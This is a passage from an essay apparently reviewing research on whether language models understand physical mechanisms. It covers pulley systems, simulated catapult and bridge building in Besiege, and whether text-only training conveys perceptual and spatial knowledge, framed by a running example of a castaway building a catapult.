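A scene with objects in boxes has no mechanism, and the text games describe their mechanisms mostly through rules. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) asked whether language models can work out what a machine does from how its parts are arranged. They chose pulley systems, which psychologists have long used to study how people picture moving machinery.

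A pulley system lets someone lift a load with less force by pulling more rope. Its *mechanical advantage* is the length of rope pulled divided by the height the load rises. Suppose A wants to hoist the 40-kilogram net of stones, and that friction and the weight of the pulleys are negligible.

In the simplest arrangement, a rope runs from the net up over a pulley on a branch and back down to A. When she pulls one metre of rope, the net rises one metre, and she has to pull as hard as if she were holding the full 40 kilograms.

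She could instead tie one end of the rope to the branch, pass the rope under a pulley on the net, and run it up over a pulley on the branch and down to her hands. Two stretches of rope would then hold the net. For the net to rise one metre, both stretches must shorten by one metre, so she has to pull two metres of rope. But she only has to pull as hard as she would to hold 20 kilograms.

Suppose she goes back to the simple arrangement but runs the rope over two more pulleys on the branch before it reaches her. The extra pulleys only change the rope's direction.

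| Arrangement | Pulleys | Stretches of rope holding the net | Rope pulled to raise it 1 m | Mechanical advantage | Force needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 1 | 1 m | 1 | weight of 40 kg |
| Doubled | 2 | 2 | 2 m | 2 | weight of 20 kg |
| With detour | 3 | 1 | 1 m | 1 | weight of 40 kg |
| Doubled, but with the lower pulley pegged to the ground | 2 | 0 | the net stays put | none | no force is enough |

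Counting pulleys gives the right mechanical advantage for the first two arrangements. But it ranks the detour highest, even though the detour takes twice as much force as the doubled rope. It also gives the last arrangement a mechanical advantage of 2, even though pulling that rope has no effect on the net.

Robertson and Wolff presented 810 pulley systems to four models: two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The models received the drawings as TikZ code rather than pictures. The code lists the shapes in a diagram and their coordinates. The mechanical advantage ranged from 1 to 5, and some systems had extra pulleys that only redirected the rope. The code also contained parts that did not belong to the system.

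GPT-4o gave the exact mechanical advantage 26.1 percent of the time, and the other three models did so between 23.1 and 23.7 percent of the time. These scores are significantly above the 20 percent that a program would get by answering "3" every time, but only by a few percentage points. The baseline is 20 percent because the five values were equally common.

The estimates were better than the exact scores suggest, because systems with a higher mechanical advantage tended to get higher estimates. The true value accounted for 42 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's average estimate for each drawing. Most of this relationship was due to the number of pulleys. When Robertson and Wolff controlled for that number and other features of the drawings, the true mechanical advantage still had a small effect on GPT-4o's estimates, no clear effect on Claude's, and a slightly negative effect on those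 of the two GPT-4 versions.

The models' estimates of mechanical advantage followed the number of pulleys in the working system. Stray pulleys, rope thickness and ceiling height did not affect them. This is a sensible shortcut, since real systems with more pulleys usually have a higher mechanical advantage.

### Systems that lift nothing

A second experiment paired each of 30 working systems with a jumbled one, whose drawing had the same number of pulleys, weights and lines of code but placed the parts at random. The models chose the working system as having the greater mechanical advantage 80.7 percent of the time. Claude 3 Opus was right in 92.0 percent of trials, while GPT-4o, the best model in the first experiment, did worst here at 71.3 percent.

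The models' explanations were often wrong even when their choices were right. In one case, GPT-4's explanation for preferring the working system was that it had more pulleys and a longer rope. Both drawings had three pulleys, and rope length doesn't affect mechanical advantage. For these models at least, written explanations are therefore poor evidence of how they reached their choices.

The third experiment replaced the jumbled drawings with ones that looked properly connected but, like the pegged pulley in the table, could not move the load. Robertson and Wolff could test only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which together chose the working system 50.8 percent of the time. On the F1 measure, which combines two kinds of accuracy, the average score went from 0.80 for the jumbled drawings to 0.42. (The 0.46 in the paper's abstract is GPT-4o's score alone.)

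GPT-4o's accuracy was 55.3 percent, just above chance. Each pair of drawings appeared in two versions with the sides swapped, and a model that understood a pair should do well on both. GPT-4o's results on the two versions were not positively correlated, and neither were Claude's. GPT-4o therefore probably did not recognise even a few of the mechanisms.

Success on jumbled drawings and failure on connected ones is what one would expect from a model that detects whether the parts belong together but doesn't trace where the force goes. B would have to trace the force to help with the catapult, because if A ties the counterweight to the upright instead of the arm, all eight parts are still connected but the catapult won't launch the coconut.

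This conclusion is uncertain because the models may have failed at geometry before they got to mechanics. A reader of TikZ code has to compare coordinates to find out whether a rope passes under a pulley, whereas A's message would simply state it. The models' success with the jumbled drawings shows that they could get some information from the coordinates, but they could probably detect random placement without following the rope from end to end. Robertson and Wolff also did not test people on the code, which most people would surely find hard.

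The wording of the third experiment may also have misled the models. They were told that both drawings showed pulley systems and that they should assume both were idealised, and then were asked which would move the block with less force. Even a model that recognised that one system couldn't move the block had to disregard the suggestion that both worked. Answering that the two were equal counted as a failure. A test that described the same 30 pairs in plain sentences and allowed "this one does not lift anything" as an answer would be easy to create and much more informative about the catapult.

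Memorised puzzles are less of a worry, because they would have raised the scores. Robertson and Wolff have kept the drawings private to keep them out of later training data, though they can't rule out that the models had learned from similar ones. They suggest testing levers and gears next, and the arm of A's catapult is a lever.

### Relations in a newer model

All four models in the pulley study date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores don't show what a model can do in late 2026. *BabyTheorist* (2026) tested a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a task with some of the same demands. The model sees examples of how objects change, then has to work out the rule and apply it to a new case. One rule reflects one object from left to right and turns another by 90 degrees twice. The model could not run code or use other tools.

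GPT-5.6 Sol solved 67.8 percent of tasks with one change and 49.2 percent of those with more than one. In one set of 100 tasks, it solved 14 of the 44 whose rule involved a relation between objects, such as lining them up or swapping their colours, and 38 of the other 56. Formatting mistakes don't explain the low scores, at least at the easiest level.

This looks like the old difficulty with pulleys, where the models did better at noticing parts than at working out what their arrangement implied. But *BabyTheorist* warns against concluding that relations are harder in general, because the difference comes from one small set of tasks. The task is also harder than reading A's message in one important way, because the model has to discover the rule itself. A would tell B how the parts go together, and any physics textbook gives the laws for ropes and weights. The result gives some reason to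 doubt that relations have become easy for newer models, but it doesn't tell us how GPT-5.6 Sol would do on the pulleys.

### Several questions about one device

The pulley experiments asked one question about each drawing, so a lucky guess counted as much as an understanding of the whole system. In *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, Gu, Dalvi and Clark (2022) had language models judge statements about the parts of everyday things as true or false. A researcher can check whether such answers are consistent with one another as well as accurate, which is a more demanding test.

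For the catapult, a set might begin like this:

- The cup and the counterweight are on opposite sides of the pivot.
- When the counterweight falls, the cup rises.
- When the counterweight falls, the cup falls.
- If the cup and the counterweight changed places, the counterweight would still be on the short end.

A model that accepts the first statement should accept the second and reject the third. The fourth is false, but a model that has only learned that counterweights belong on the short end will probably accept it. Guessing gives an even chance of being right on each statement, but less than a one in 250 chance of being right on eight unrelated ones. With everyday objects, a model could get many answers from memory, since facts such as a bicycle having two wheels appear in many texts.

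Even if a model's answers are coherent, its actions might not match them. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, move files while other events locked and unlocked them. A message reported that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the model had to work that out from the history.

Most of the improvement from reasoning came from what the models wrote just before each action. Notes from earlier turns helped less, and when a later event made a note wrong, models that did not reason again mostly failed to adjust. Surprisingly, an accurate table of all the locks did not help as much as reasoning, so having a correct record was evidently not enough for these models to act on it.

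Mouseli and Moayedi also found that a model's answer about the locks and its next command depended on different parts of the prompt. A model like this might correctly tell A which knot holds down the arm and then advise her to untie a different one.

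## Tasks that require inventing or building a device

A wanted a working catapult, so the most direct test of a language model in B's place is to let it build one. It can do this by writing instructions for a simulator. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2025) tested catapults this way in *Agentic Design of Compositional Machines*. They used BesiegeField, an adapted version of Besiege, a computer game in which players build medieval machines to destroy castles.

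### From a request to a throw

A trial goes through six steps:

1. The model reads a request, a list of parts and the rules for joining them. For the catapult, the request is to throw a boulder far, high and fast, with a reminder to apply the principle of leverage.
2. The model writes a construction program. Each line adds one part and names the existing part, and the face of that part, to which the new one attaches.
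3. A parser checks that the program is complete and that no parts overlap.
4. The game runs the machine under gravity. Joints can break.
5. The boulder's distance in a fixed direction is the score. A wall around the building area stops machines from simply rolling the boulder out.
6. The model receives a written report of what happened and revises the machine.

The experiments used 27 kinds of part. These include close equivalents of most of A's parts, such as logs, hinges, a container for the projectile and a heavy block to use as a counterweight. They also include springs, but no rope.

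Here is the throwing arm of a catapult designed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025:

| Number | Part | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | wooden block at the top of a tower | block 7, below it |
| 10 | rotating block, which works as a motor | block 8 |
| 11 | log | block 10 |
| 12 | container | log 11 |
| 13 | boulder | container 12 |

Before running a simulation, Gemini reviewed this design and wrote that the tower, a single column of three blocks with no bracing, was too weak and would collapse. A later version added a counterweight and two rubber bands but kept the single column. In the simulation, block 8 broke after 0.4 seconds, and the boulder ended up behind its starting point. Gemini wrote that the rubber bands were probably tearing the tower apart, since they ran from the tower to the base and did not touch the arm they were supposed to power. To check this, it requested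 the movements of block 8 and the lengths of the bands.

The model had identified the weak part from the text alone, which is what A would want from B. It had also tied the bands to the wrong part and left the weak tower in place. One example chosen by the researchers can't show how often such reviews are right. They also compared machines built with and without a review before simulation. Gemini's catapults threw the boulder an average of 8.2 units with the review and 5.7 without it, while the average for OpenAI's o3 fell from 3.1 units without the review to zero with it. These averages cover only five machines for Gemini and three for o3.

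### How far the boulders went

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways for a model to design a machine. In the simplest, the model designs the whole machine in one go. In the next, it drafts the whole machine and then revises it using reports from the simulator. In the most elaborate, it divides the machine into modules, such as a base and a throwing arm, builds them one after another, and then revises the result. The table gives the average and longest throws in the game's units of length.

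| Model | One draft | Draft and revisions | Modules and revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 / 9.0 | 4.7 / 22.0 | 9.8 / 18.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.9 / 5.2 | 9.1 / 14.0 | 2.0 / 11.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 1.8 / 9.2 | 5.1 / 12.0 | 3.9 / 6.5 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 3.2 / 8.2 | 4.8 / 9.1 | 1.7 / 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.2 / 4.8 | 1.2 / 4.9 | 2.3 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.5 / 4.9 | 3.1 / 5.2 | 2.4 / 4.9 |
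| Kimi K2 | 2.6 / 9.1 | 2.8 / 11.4 | 5.4 / 12.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.2 / 5.6 | 1.3 / 5.9 | 3.6 / 11.8 |

These averages count a machine that could not be built as zero, so they depend on both how often a model's machines can be built and how well those machines work. With modules, five of Gemini's eight catapults could be built. Those five threw the boulder 15.7 units on average, and 15.7 × 5/8 gives the 9.8 in the table. Only three of o3's eight could be built, and they averaged 5.3 units.

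A machine can be buildable and still throw nothing. Seven of DeepSeek-V3's eight first drafts with modules were buildable, but their average throw was zero. Revision could also make buildable machines unbuildable. All eight of Llama's first drafts were buildable, but none were after the first revision, so its figures in the last column describe the drafts. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 separately, and it went from eight buildable catapults to one after the first revision and none at the end.

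To find out how much the simulator contributed, the researchers wrote a program without a language model that randomly assembled and changed legal machines, keeping whichever scored best. Its first catapults averaged 0.9 units, more than the first module-built drafts of o3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder. Gemini's drafts averaged 8.5 units, so luck is a poor explanation for them.

Codex 5.5, a coding agent from OpenAI, was the newest system in the study and the best at building cars, the study's other main task. Its cars travelled up to 48.6 units, compared with 41.5 for Gemini's in the same three-stage test. But its buildable catapults averaged only 1.4 units after revision, or 5.9 when it could look at pictures of its machines. A car works if its wheels point the right way and its frame is stable. A catapult's parts also have to act on one another in the right order, and Codex's programming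 skill evidently did not enable it to design machines that do this.

### Good plans, badly joined parts

Some failures came from poor planning, such as leaving out an essential part or choosing a mechanism that couldn't work. In many others, the model described a sensible catapult but wrote a program for a different machine. It connected the wrong parts, turned a part the wrong way or ignored some of its own plan. Even small errors could stop a machine from working. One of Gemini's designs was based on a sound idea, but the container was in the wrong place and the boulder went nowhere. The machine worked after the researchers moved a few parts by hand.

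Zhang and colleagues tried to separate planning from building by giving Gemini's written reasoning to other models and asking them to write the construction program. This resembles A's message to B more closely than anything else in the study, because one system describes a device and another has to assemble it. The resulting devices looked more like catapults and often threw farther, but they still had parts attached or oriented incorrectly.

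One reason may be that the models struggle to detect overlapping blocks from a program. In a separate test, the researchers gave them programs for faulty machines, along with the block sizes, and asked which blocks overlapped. Gemini found 41.6 percent of the overlapping pairs, Qwen3-Coder and Doubao 20.8 percent each, and o3 14.3 percent. Claude Opus 4, Kimi K2 and Llama found less than 4 percent. A model that can't tell from a program that two logs occupy the same space will have trouble noticing that the arm is going to hit the tower. But this weakness doesn't fully explain the results, because Kimi K2 was nearly the worst at finding overlaps and had the second-best average for catapults built from modules.

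The models generally did better when they learned more about how a throw had gone. When Gemini received only the score after each attempt, its buildable catapults threw an average of 9.7 units. With a report on the boulder's path, broken parts and any other details it requested, the average was 15.7. Claude Opus 4's average rose from 5.8 to 9.1, but o3 did slightly worse with the full report. A could send such information by telegraph, for instance that the post snapped before the arm had moved. Adding rounds of revision helped less, with Gemini averaging 15.0 after two rounds and 16.4 after ten.

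### Connections and coordinates

Besiege normally stores a machine as a list of parts with their positions and rotations, and works out the connections from those. A model that writes in this format has to calculate each part's position so that its end meets the face of the next one. Adding a block to a tower changes the position of everything above that block. If the model instead writes a program of attachments, the parser calculates the positions, and an instruction such as "attach the log to the rotating block" remains correct however tall the tower is.

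When the models had to use positions, Gemini's first catapults threw an average of 5.0 units instead of 8.5, though its longest throw rose from 9.1 to 12.9. Kimi K2's average fell from 7.2 to zero. Three other models, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Llama, produced no usable file. These three results are hard to interpret, because a file the parser can't read may indicate trouble with the format rather than with spatial reasoning.

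Written instructions like A's are closer to the list of attachments than to coordinates. She would write that the arm turns on a peg through the post, without giving the peg's coordinates. As with the pulley drawings, poor results with coordinates are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle A's message. But attachments leave out some spatial facts that matter. The researchers normally added a summary of which way each part faced and which faces were free. When they removed it, the average throw of Claude's revised catapults dropped from 5.4 units to 0.2, although each condition had only two machines.

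### Training on simulated throws

Zhang and colleagues also examined whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (14 billion parameters), could learn to build by trial and error. Before the trial and error began, they trained Qwen to imitate machines designed by Gemini, along with Gemini's reasoning. Gemini designed 250 machines for each of 100 requests, and the researchers kept the 9,982 that were valid and had a physical function.

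Then came *reinforcement learning*. The model writes a batch of programs for the same request, the simulator scores each machine, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward for a catapult was

R = V × h × d,

where h is the boulder's greatest height and d its greatest distance in the target direction. V is 1 if the machine is buildable and the boulder rises above three metres, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying height by distance gives little reward to a machine that tosses the boulder straight up or pushes it along the ground.

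The researchers generated 50 catapults with each version of the model:

| Version of Qwen | Buildable | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 0.06 | 2.41 |
| After imitation | 9 | 0.11 | 5.54 |
| After reinforcement learning | 12 | 0.13 | 5.92 |
| After both | 11 | 0.14 | 7.14 |

The best score almost tripled, but the model built no more working machines than before. An average of 0.14 over 50 machines is a total of 7, so a single catapult accounts for nearly all of the result in the last row. Zhang and colleagues argue that the best of many attempts is what counts in design, because an engineer can simulate them all and keep one. That is reasonable for an engineer with a simulator, but A needs the first design to work because there is a bear nearby and the supply of logs is limited.

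Training also made the catapults more alike. The researchers counted how many changes it takes to turn one machine's list of attachments into another's. The average fell from about 11 early in training to about 2 at the end, compared with 16 for 20 catapults by human players. The model mostly corrected details, such as the angle of a part, within a design it already had.

Some evidence suggests that the model learned more than how to build catapults. When a version trained on throwing was asked to design cars, its best car travelled 43.7 units, compared with 19.1 for the original model's best and 45.7 for a version trained on cars. However, only 28 of its 50 cars were buildable, compared with 46 for the original.

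### People with the same parts

The study included 57 people, most with little or no experience of this game. They watched a ten-minute introduction, practised for 20 minutes and then had up to an hour and a half to build either a catapult or a machine for carrying a stone. Their catapults threw the boulder farther than the models' did, and their carrying machines moved the stone about as far on average.

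Experienced players are much better than either. In the throwing task, their average was so far above the models' scores that the researchers used a broken axis to fit both on one chart. In the carrying task, an experienced player moved the stone 88.8 units on average and 214.8 at best, while Gemini moved it 32.6 on average and 45.8 at best.

The beginners switched between planning, quick trials and complete redesigns, whereas the models tended to keep adjusting the mechanism they had started with. The beginners were also less likely to expect success from a machine that then failed, but this comparison is shaky because the researchers measured expectations differently in the two groups. They used questionnaires and recordings for people, but for models they searched the text for words such as "stable" or "success" followed by words such as "failed". That search may measure how confidently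 a model writes as much as what it predicts.

People could also see their machines and rotate them on the screen, while the standard tests gave the models only text. Like the models, B would be unable to see his machine, at least until he started building it.

About half the participants received a design plan without knowing that Gemini had written it. They mentioned an average of 1.6 alternative kinds of machine, compared with 2.2 in the other group. This suggests that people who start from somebody else's plan may also settle on one mechanism, as language models tend to do.

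### Bridges, vehicles and rockets

A second study used Besiege for other kinds of construction. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BuildArena*, set three tasks, each at three levels of difficulty:

- **Transport.** The model builds a vehicle. At the easiest level the request specifies four wheels, while at higher levels it gives no design and the vehicle has to carry a load.
- **Support.** The model builds a bridge that holds a weight over a gap. The gap gets wider at each level.
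- **Lift.** The model builds a rocket engine that produces more thrust than its own weight, then an aircraft that takes off, then an aircraft made from an engine and a frame that it has to build separately and join.

The models built their machines one action at a time. After each action, a program either returned a text description of the structure's new state or rejected the action and gave the reason, for example that two parts would collide. Xia and colleagues had each model attempt every level 64 times. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts at levels 1, 2 and 3 for three of the nine models in their main comparison.

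| Task | GPT-5 | Grok-4 | Claude-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 78 / 23 / 27 | 25 / 0 / 9 | 17 / 5 / 16 |
| Support | 86 / 59 / 11 | 47 / 16 / 0 | 8 / 2 / 0 |
| Lift | 95 / 11 / 17 | 31 / 31 / 3 | 11 / 2 / 0 |

GPT-5 did far better here than with catapults. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but the method of building probably matters. In BesiegeField, a model writes out a whole machine or module before it learns whether any parts collide. In *BuildArena*, it learns of collisions immediately, and the program keeps an exact record of where everything is. The model therefore has less to track internally, much as it does when it writes out the steps in a long series of swaps.

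The number of parts is only one source of difficulty in building bridges. GPT-5's bridges had 40 parts on average at the easiest level and 116 at the hardest. If each part had the same small chance of ruining the bridge, a success rate of 86 percent with 40 parts would imply about 65 percent with 116, but the actual rate was 11 percent. A longer bridge also bends more under the same weight, so a joint that holds in a short one may fail. The 65 percent estimate is crude because average part counts may hide large differences between attempts, but it suggests that wide bridges require better mechanics as well as more care.

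None of these tasks requires a part to let go at the right moment, as the catapult does. But the hardest version of Lift is similar to the catapult in that the model must fit together two structures it has built separately. GPT-5 succeeded in about one in six attempts.

### Building a catapult and understanding A's

Building in Besiege is much simpler than building on a beach, because the parts come in standard sizes and snap together, and a builder never has to wonder whether a knot will slip or a branch is rotten. Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not direct evidence of real engineering ability. A model that builds good catapults in the game might still fail with driftwood.

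Catapults are familiar, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to answer Bender and Koller. A's device was new to the octopus, but a model can get a base, a pivot, an arm and a counterweight from what it has read about siege engines. Besiege players also publish their designs, and the request itself mentions leverage. The models did worst on the attachments, which are harder to get from memory because they depend on the faces and dimensions of these particular blocks.

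That pattern could mean that the models have learned how people talk about catapults but lack a usable representation of one. Or they could have a rough representation that is good enough to spot a weak tower but too imprecise for a simulator in which a container on the wrong face ruins the throw. The overlap test suggests that Gemini has a rough representation and that some of the others have hardly any. Most of the models tested improved when given more detailed reports about a failed throw, which should have been of little use if they had no representation at all.

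BesiegeField also requires a new design, whereas B only had to follow and improve A's, which is in some ways easier. A closer test would describe an odd device in plain sentences, such as one whose counterweight pulls the arm sideways through a gap between two posts. Before the simulation is run, the model would write the attachments, predict the throw and name the change that would help most. We could then check whether it had followed the description, using its attachments, and whether it could work out what the device does, using its prediction.

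The scores will also soon be out of date. Zhang and colleagues tested only widely used models, partly to match their human study, and apart from Codex 5.5, the models in both studies come from 2025 or earlier. The scores therefore don't show what the leading models of late 2026 would build. But Codex's poor catapults are some reason to doubt that general progress in programming will be enough to produce good ones.

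### The bear again

A's request for a weapon against the bear also calls for a device. GPT-2 failed to help, but GPT-3 gave reasonable advice. Whether this counts against the octopus argument depends partly on what a good answer would be, which Bender and Koller did not specify.

Critics have objected that the question has no single right answer. The usual advice in North America is to fight back against a black bear that attacks, with whatever is at hand, but to play dead if a brown bear attacks in self-defence. A doesn't say which kind is chasing her. On this view, GPT-2's failure was less clear than it looked, and critics say that later models answer correctly once the question names the species. (GPT-2's suggestion to hold the sticks overhead was even half right, because looking bigger can discourage a black bear.)

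Naming the bear's species makes the question fair but also much easier to answer from memory, and Michael discounted GPT-3's advice because it could be given from memory. The original question is hard to look up but also hard to mark, because a judge who already doubts the model can find fault with nearly any advice about fighting a bear with two sticks.

A version with more materials would be easier to judge. Suppose A has two sticks, a length of rope and a sharp shell, and the model suggests tying the shell to a stick to make a spear. Someone could check whether the rope is long enough, whether the binding would hold when the spear hits something and whether A could finish it in time. If the model and people answered many such problems under the same conditions, researchers could tell whether the model fails because it doesn't know the materials or because it improvises badly.

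## Text-only training compared with images and feedback

GPT-5's good bridges in Besiege don't refute Bender and Koller, because images or feedback on its answers could have supplied what they say text lacks. Failures don't clearly support them either. GPT-4o had learned from pictures and still could not recognise pulley systems that lift nothing, so its problem may have little to do with what text leaves out.

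Comparing models trained on different kinds of data could distinguish between these explanations. This is hard with the best models because few still learn from text alone.

### Which current models are text-only

The clearest recent examples come from Zhipu AI, a Chinese company also known as Zai. It released GLM-5 in February 2026 as a text-to-text model with 744 billion parameters, trained on 28.5 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), according to LeMagIT's *LLM : la concurrence chinoise gagne du terrain*. In June, the blogger thezvi listed lack of vision among the practical difficulties of its successor, GLM-5.2, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*. He still thought it was probably the strongest open model, and arguably only four to seven months behind the frontier on its core tasks. By November, the company had added visual understanding in GLM-5.4, according to TechNode's *Zhipu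 rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

A model that accepts only text may have learned partly from text that other models wrote. When LeMagIT described GLM-5, Zhipu had disclosed little about its training and had not published a technical report. The blogger also asserts that GLM-5.2 is "distilled from Claude", which would mean it learned partly from Claude's output. Claude has learned from images, so some of what it learned from them could have reached GLM-5.2 as text. The same could happen to any model trained on recent web pages, since chatbots now write many of them.

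Zhipu also trained GLM-5 with reinforcement learning. Bender and Koller concede that unit tests add something to form, so a text model that is rewarded for working programs has learned from more than the form their argument is about. But such feedback doesn't always add much. In BesiegeField, reinforcement learning on simulated throws hardly changed how many of Qwen's catapults could be built.

Other developers include images from the start of training. LeMagIT reports that Moonshot AI included a small share of images in the first stage of training Kimi K2.5 and gradually increased it. In the next stage, which came before reinforcement learning, the model received visual data only as programs and text. Moonshot says this still improved its ability to locate and count objects in pictures. Nobody can tell from the finished model what it would have learned without the images.

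The best test cases are therefore *base models*, which are trained only to predict text. Examples include the LLaMA and Pythia models with binding tags. But base models are much weaker than the models people use in 2026.

### Colours and directions

Colour is a good test of what a model can learn from text, because researchers can measure it and a text-only model has never seen it. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used 330 colour samples that 51 people had each named. Each sample has three coordinates, which give its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. Samples that look alike have similar coordinates.

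The researchers took the vectors that BERT and two similar models compute for common colour words in sentences such as "the skirt is red". For each colour sample, they averaged the vectors of the names people had given it, then trained a linear probe to predict the sample's coordinates from this average. The probe's selectivity here is the share of the variation in the coordinates that it explains, minus the share it explains when the coordinates are shuffled among the samples.

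The best model scored 0.78, so its vectors clearly reflect how colours look. But simple counts of which words occur near each colour word scored between 0.70 and 0.72. Text evidently contains a lot of information about colour, and a very simple learner can extract most of it.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Patel and Pavlick tested whether a few examples are enough to connect a text-only model's words to something outside ordinary text, using several models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. In one test, described in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they gave each model grids of text characters in which the position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "north". The examples covered only some directions, and the model then had to name others in new grids. The smaller models did poorly, but the largest could name several directions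 that the examples had left out.

A second test paired colour names with the three numbers that computers use to display colours. GPT-3's training data surely included such pairs from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick also ran a "rotated" version, in which every colour got the wrong numbers but the relations between colours stayed the same. For example, reds might get the numbers for greens, with similar reds getting the numbers for similar greens. *Representation in large language models* reports that the right name was among the model's top three answers 36 percent of the time, with or without the rotation. That is far from perfect, but memorised pairs can't explain why the model did equally well on the rotated version.

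Patel and Pavlick conclude that a large text-only model might need only a little data to ground its words. If they are right, an octopus that had learned how A's words relate to one another might need to see only a few objects from the beach before it could identify others. But the colours and directions they studied are unusually favourable cases. You can't work out what a coconut looks like from seeing a rope and a stick, as you can work out where northeast is from knowing north and east.

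Text can also mislead about appearances. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025) gives the example that "green banana" is more common in text than "yellow banana", because people rarely mention a banana's colour when it is yellow. The paper adds that recent language models have done better with colour, and that researchers report promising results for taste, touch, smell and sound.

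### Ratings of everyday concepts

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) covered far more of the vocabulary. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and compared the results with ratings from thousands of people. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, six covered the senses, and five covered movements of parts of the body. One question was how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked them about human beings instead.

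Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, had learned from text. Their counterparts, GPT-4 and Gemini, had also learned from images. The table gives some of the correlations with human ratings for the OpenAI models, where 1 means that a model put the words in the same order as people did. Most of the figures come from an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

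| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad it is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by seeing | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. They found no sign that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4. The researchers suggest that people describe movement less often than sights, or that movement is harder to learn about without a body.

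They also found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision in people's ratings. The strength of a scale's relation to vision explained 70 percent of the variation in that improvement, and 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. They conclude that visual input was a major factor in GPT-4's improvement.

GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 is much weaker evidence for the value of images than it looks. The two models differ in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, and GPT-3.5 had the most room to improve on two of the vision-related scales because it did so badly on them. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further evidence that language models struggle with the senses, but it also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's scores without images.

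A later study, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026), casts more doubt on the role of images. It started with GPT-4o-mini, which can process images. The model's ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, worse than GPT-3.5's. After extra training on human ratings, the model scored above 0.8 on seven of the eleven scales for senses and movement.

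The ratings were only numbers, so the model improved without seeing or touching anything more. It may have already known the answers and needed to learn how to express them, or it may have learned how people fill in this questionnaire. There is some support for the second explanation, because training in a question-and-answer format produced no improvement on five of the eleven scales. Either way, a low score before such training doesn't show that text lacks the information.

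*The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list the properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in earlier experiments, and found a large gap between the models' lists and people's. It also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that relate to the senses and to inner states, so the models may represent more about experience than their lists suggest.

### What text prepares a model to see

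Another way to measure what text conveys is to train a model on text, then add image input and see what helps the model use it. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in more than 100 controlled runs in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. Most of their models had 3 billion parameters and learned from 30 billion tokens of text from sources such as web pages, literature, mathematics or computer code. The researchers then connected each model to a network that turns images into vectors, trained the combination on captions and questions about pictures, and tested it on 16 sets of visual questions.

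The type of text mattered. Models trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or texts about art or food did especially well on questions about space, counting and visual puzzles. When Han and colleagues varied the mixture, a small amount of text describing the visible world was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. Adding text that involves reasoning helped until it made up about three quarters of the total. Recognising what is in a picture depended more on the later training with images.

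The differences were small, however. Average scores for the mixtures in their main search ranged from 30.7 to 32.7 percent. Han and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so it is hard to say how much of that difference is due to chance. They also trained two larger models on a trillion tokens each. The one with more reasoning text scored 38.6 percent overall, against 37.3 for the other, but it was only 0.3 points ahead on the questions about space and counting, where reasoning text should have helped most.

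The contents of the training text may be more interesting for the catapult than the scores. A language model classified 13.5 percent of the web passages and 27.9 percent of the literary passages as describing spatial arrangements or relations between parts and wholes. People write about how things fit together quite often, even if they seldom mention that bananas are yellow. The study used only still images, so it can't show how well text prepares a model to understand a swinging arm.

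### What a catapult builder needs to know

B has little use for much of what text conveys poorly. He doesn't need to know what a coconut smells like, and the catapult works the same whatever its colour. He needs to know about relations, functions and a few physical laws, which text seems to convey much better.

| Knowledge | How text conveys it | Use for the catapult |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts are joined | A states it | essential |
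| What ropes and pivots do | common in stories and instructions | essential |
| How levers work | physics textbooks explain it | essential |
| Exact shapes | usually only roughly | whether the coconut leaves the cup cleanly |
| How materials feel | poorly | judging whether a branch or knot will hold |
| Effort | well as a number, poorly as a sensation | loading and releasing the arm |

The effort of holding the rope shows why one has to be careful with the ratings. With the arm level, the stones have a turning effect of 20 and the cup and coconut have 4, so the rope must supply the other 16. It pulls two metres from the pivot, so it must hold the weight of 16 / 2 = 8 kilograms. B can work this out without having pulled on a rope. A model could be wrong about how much people experience ropes with their hands and arms and still get the 8 kilograms right.

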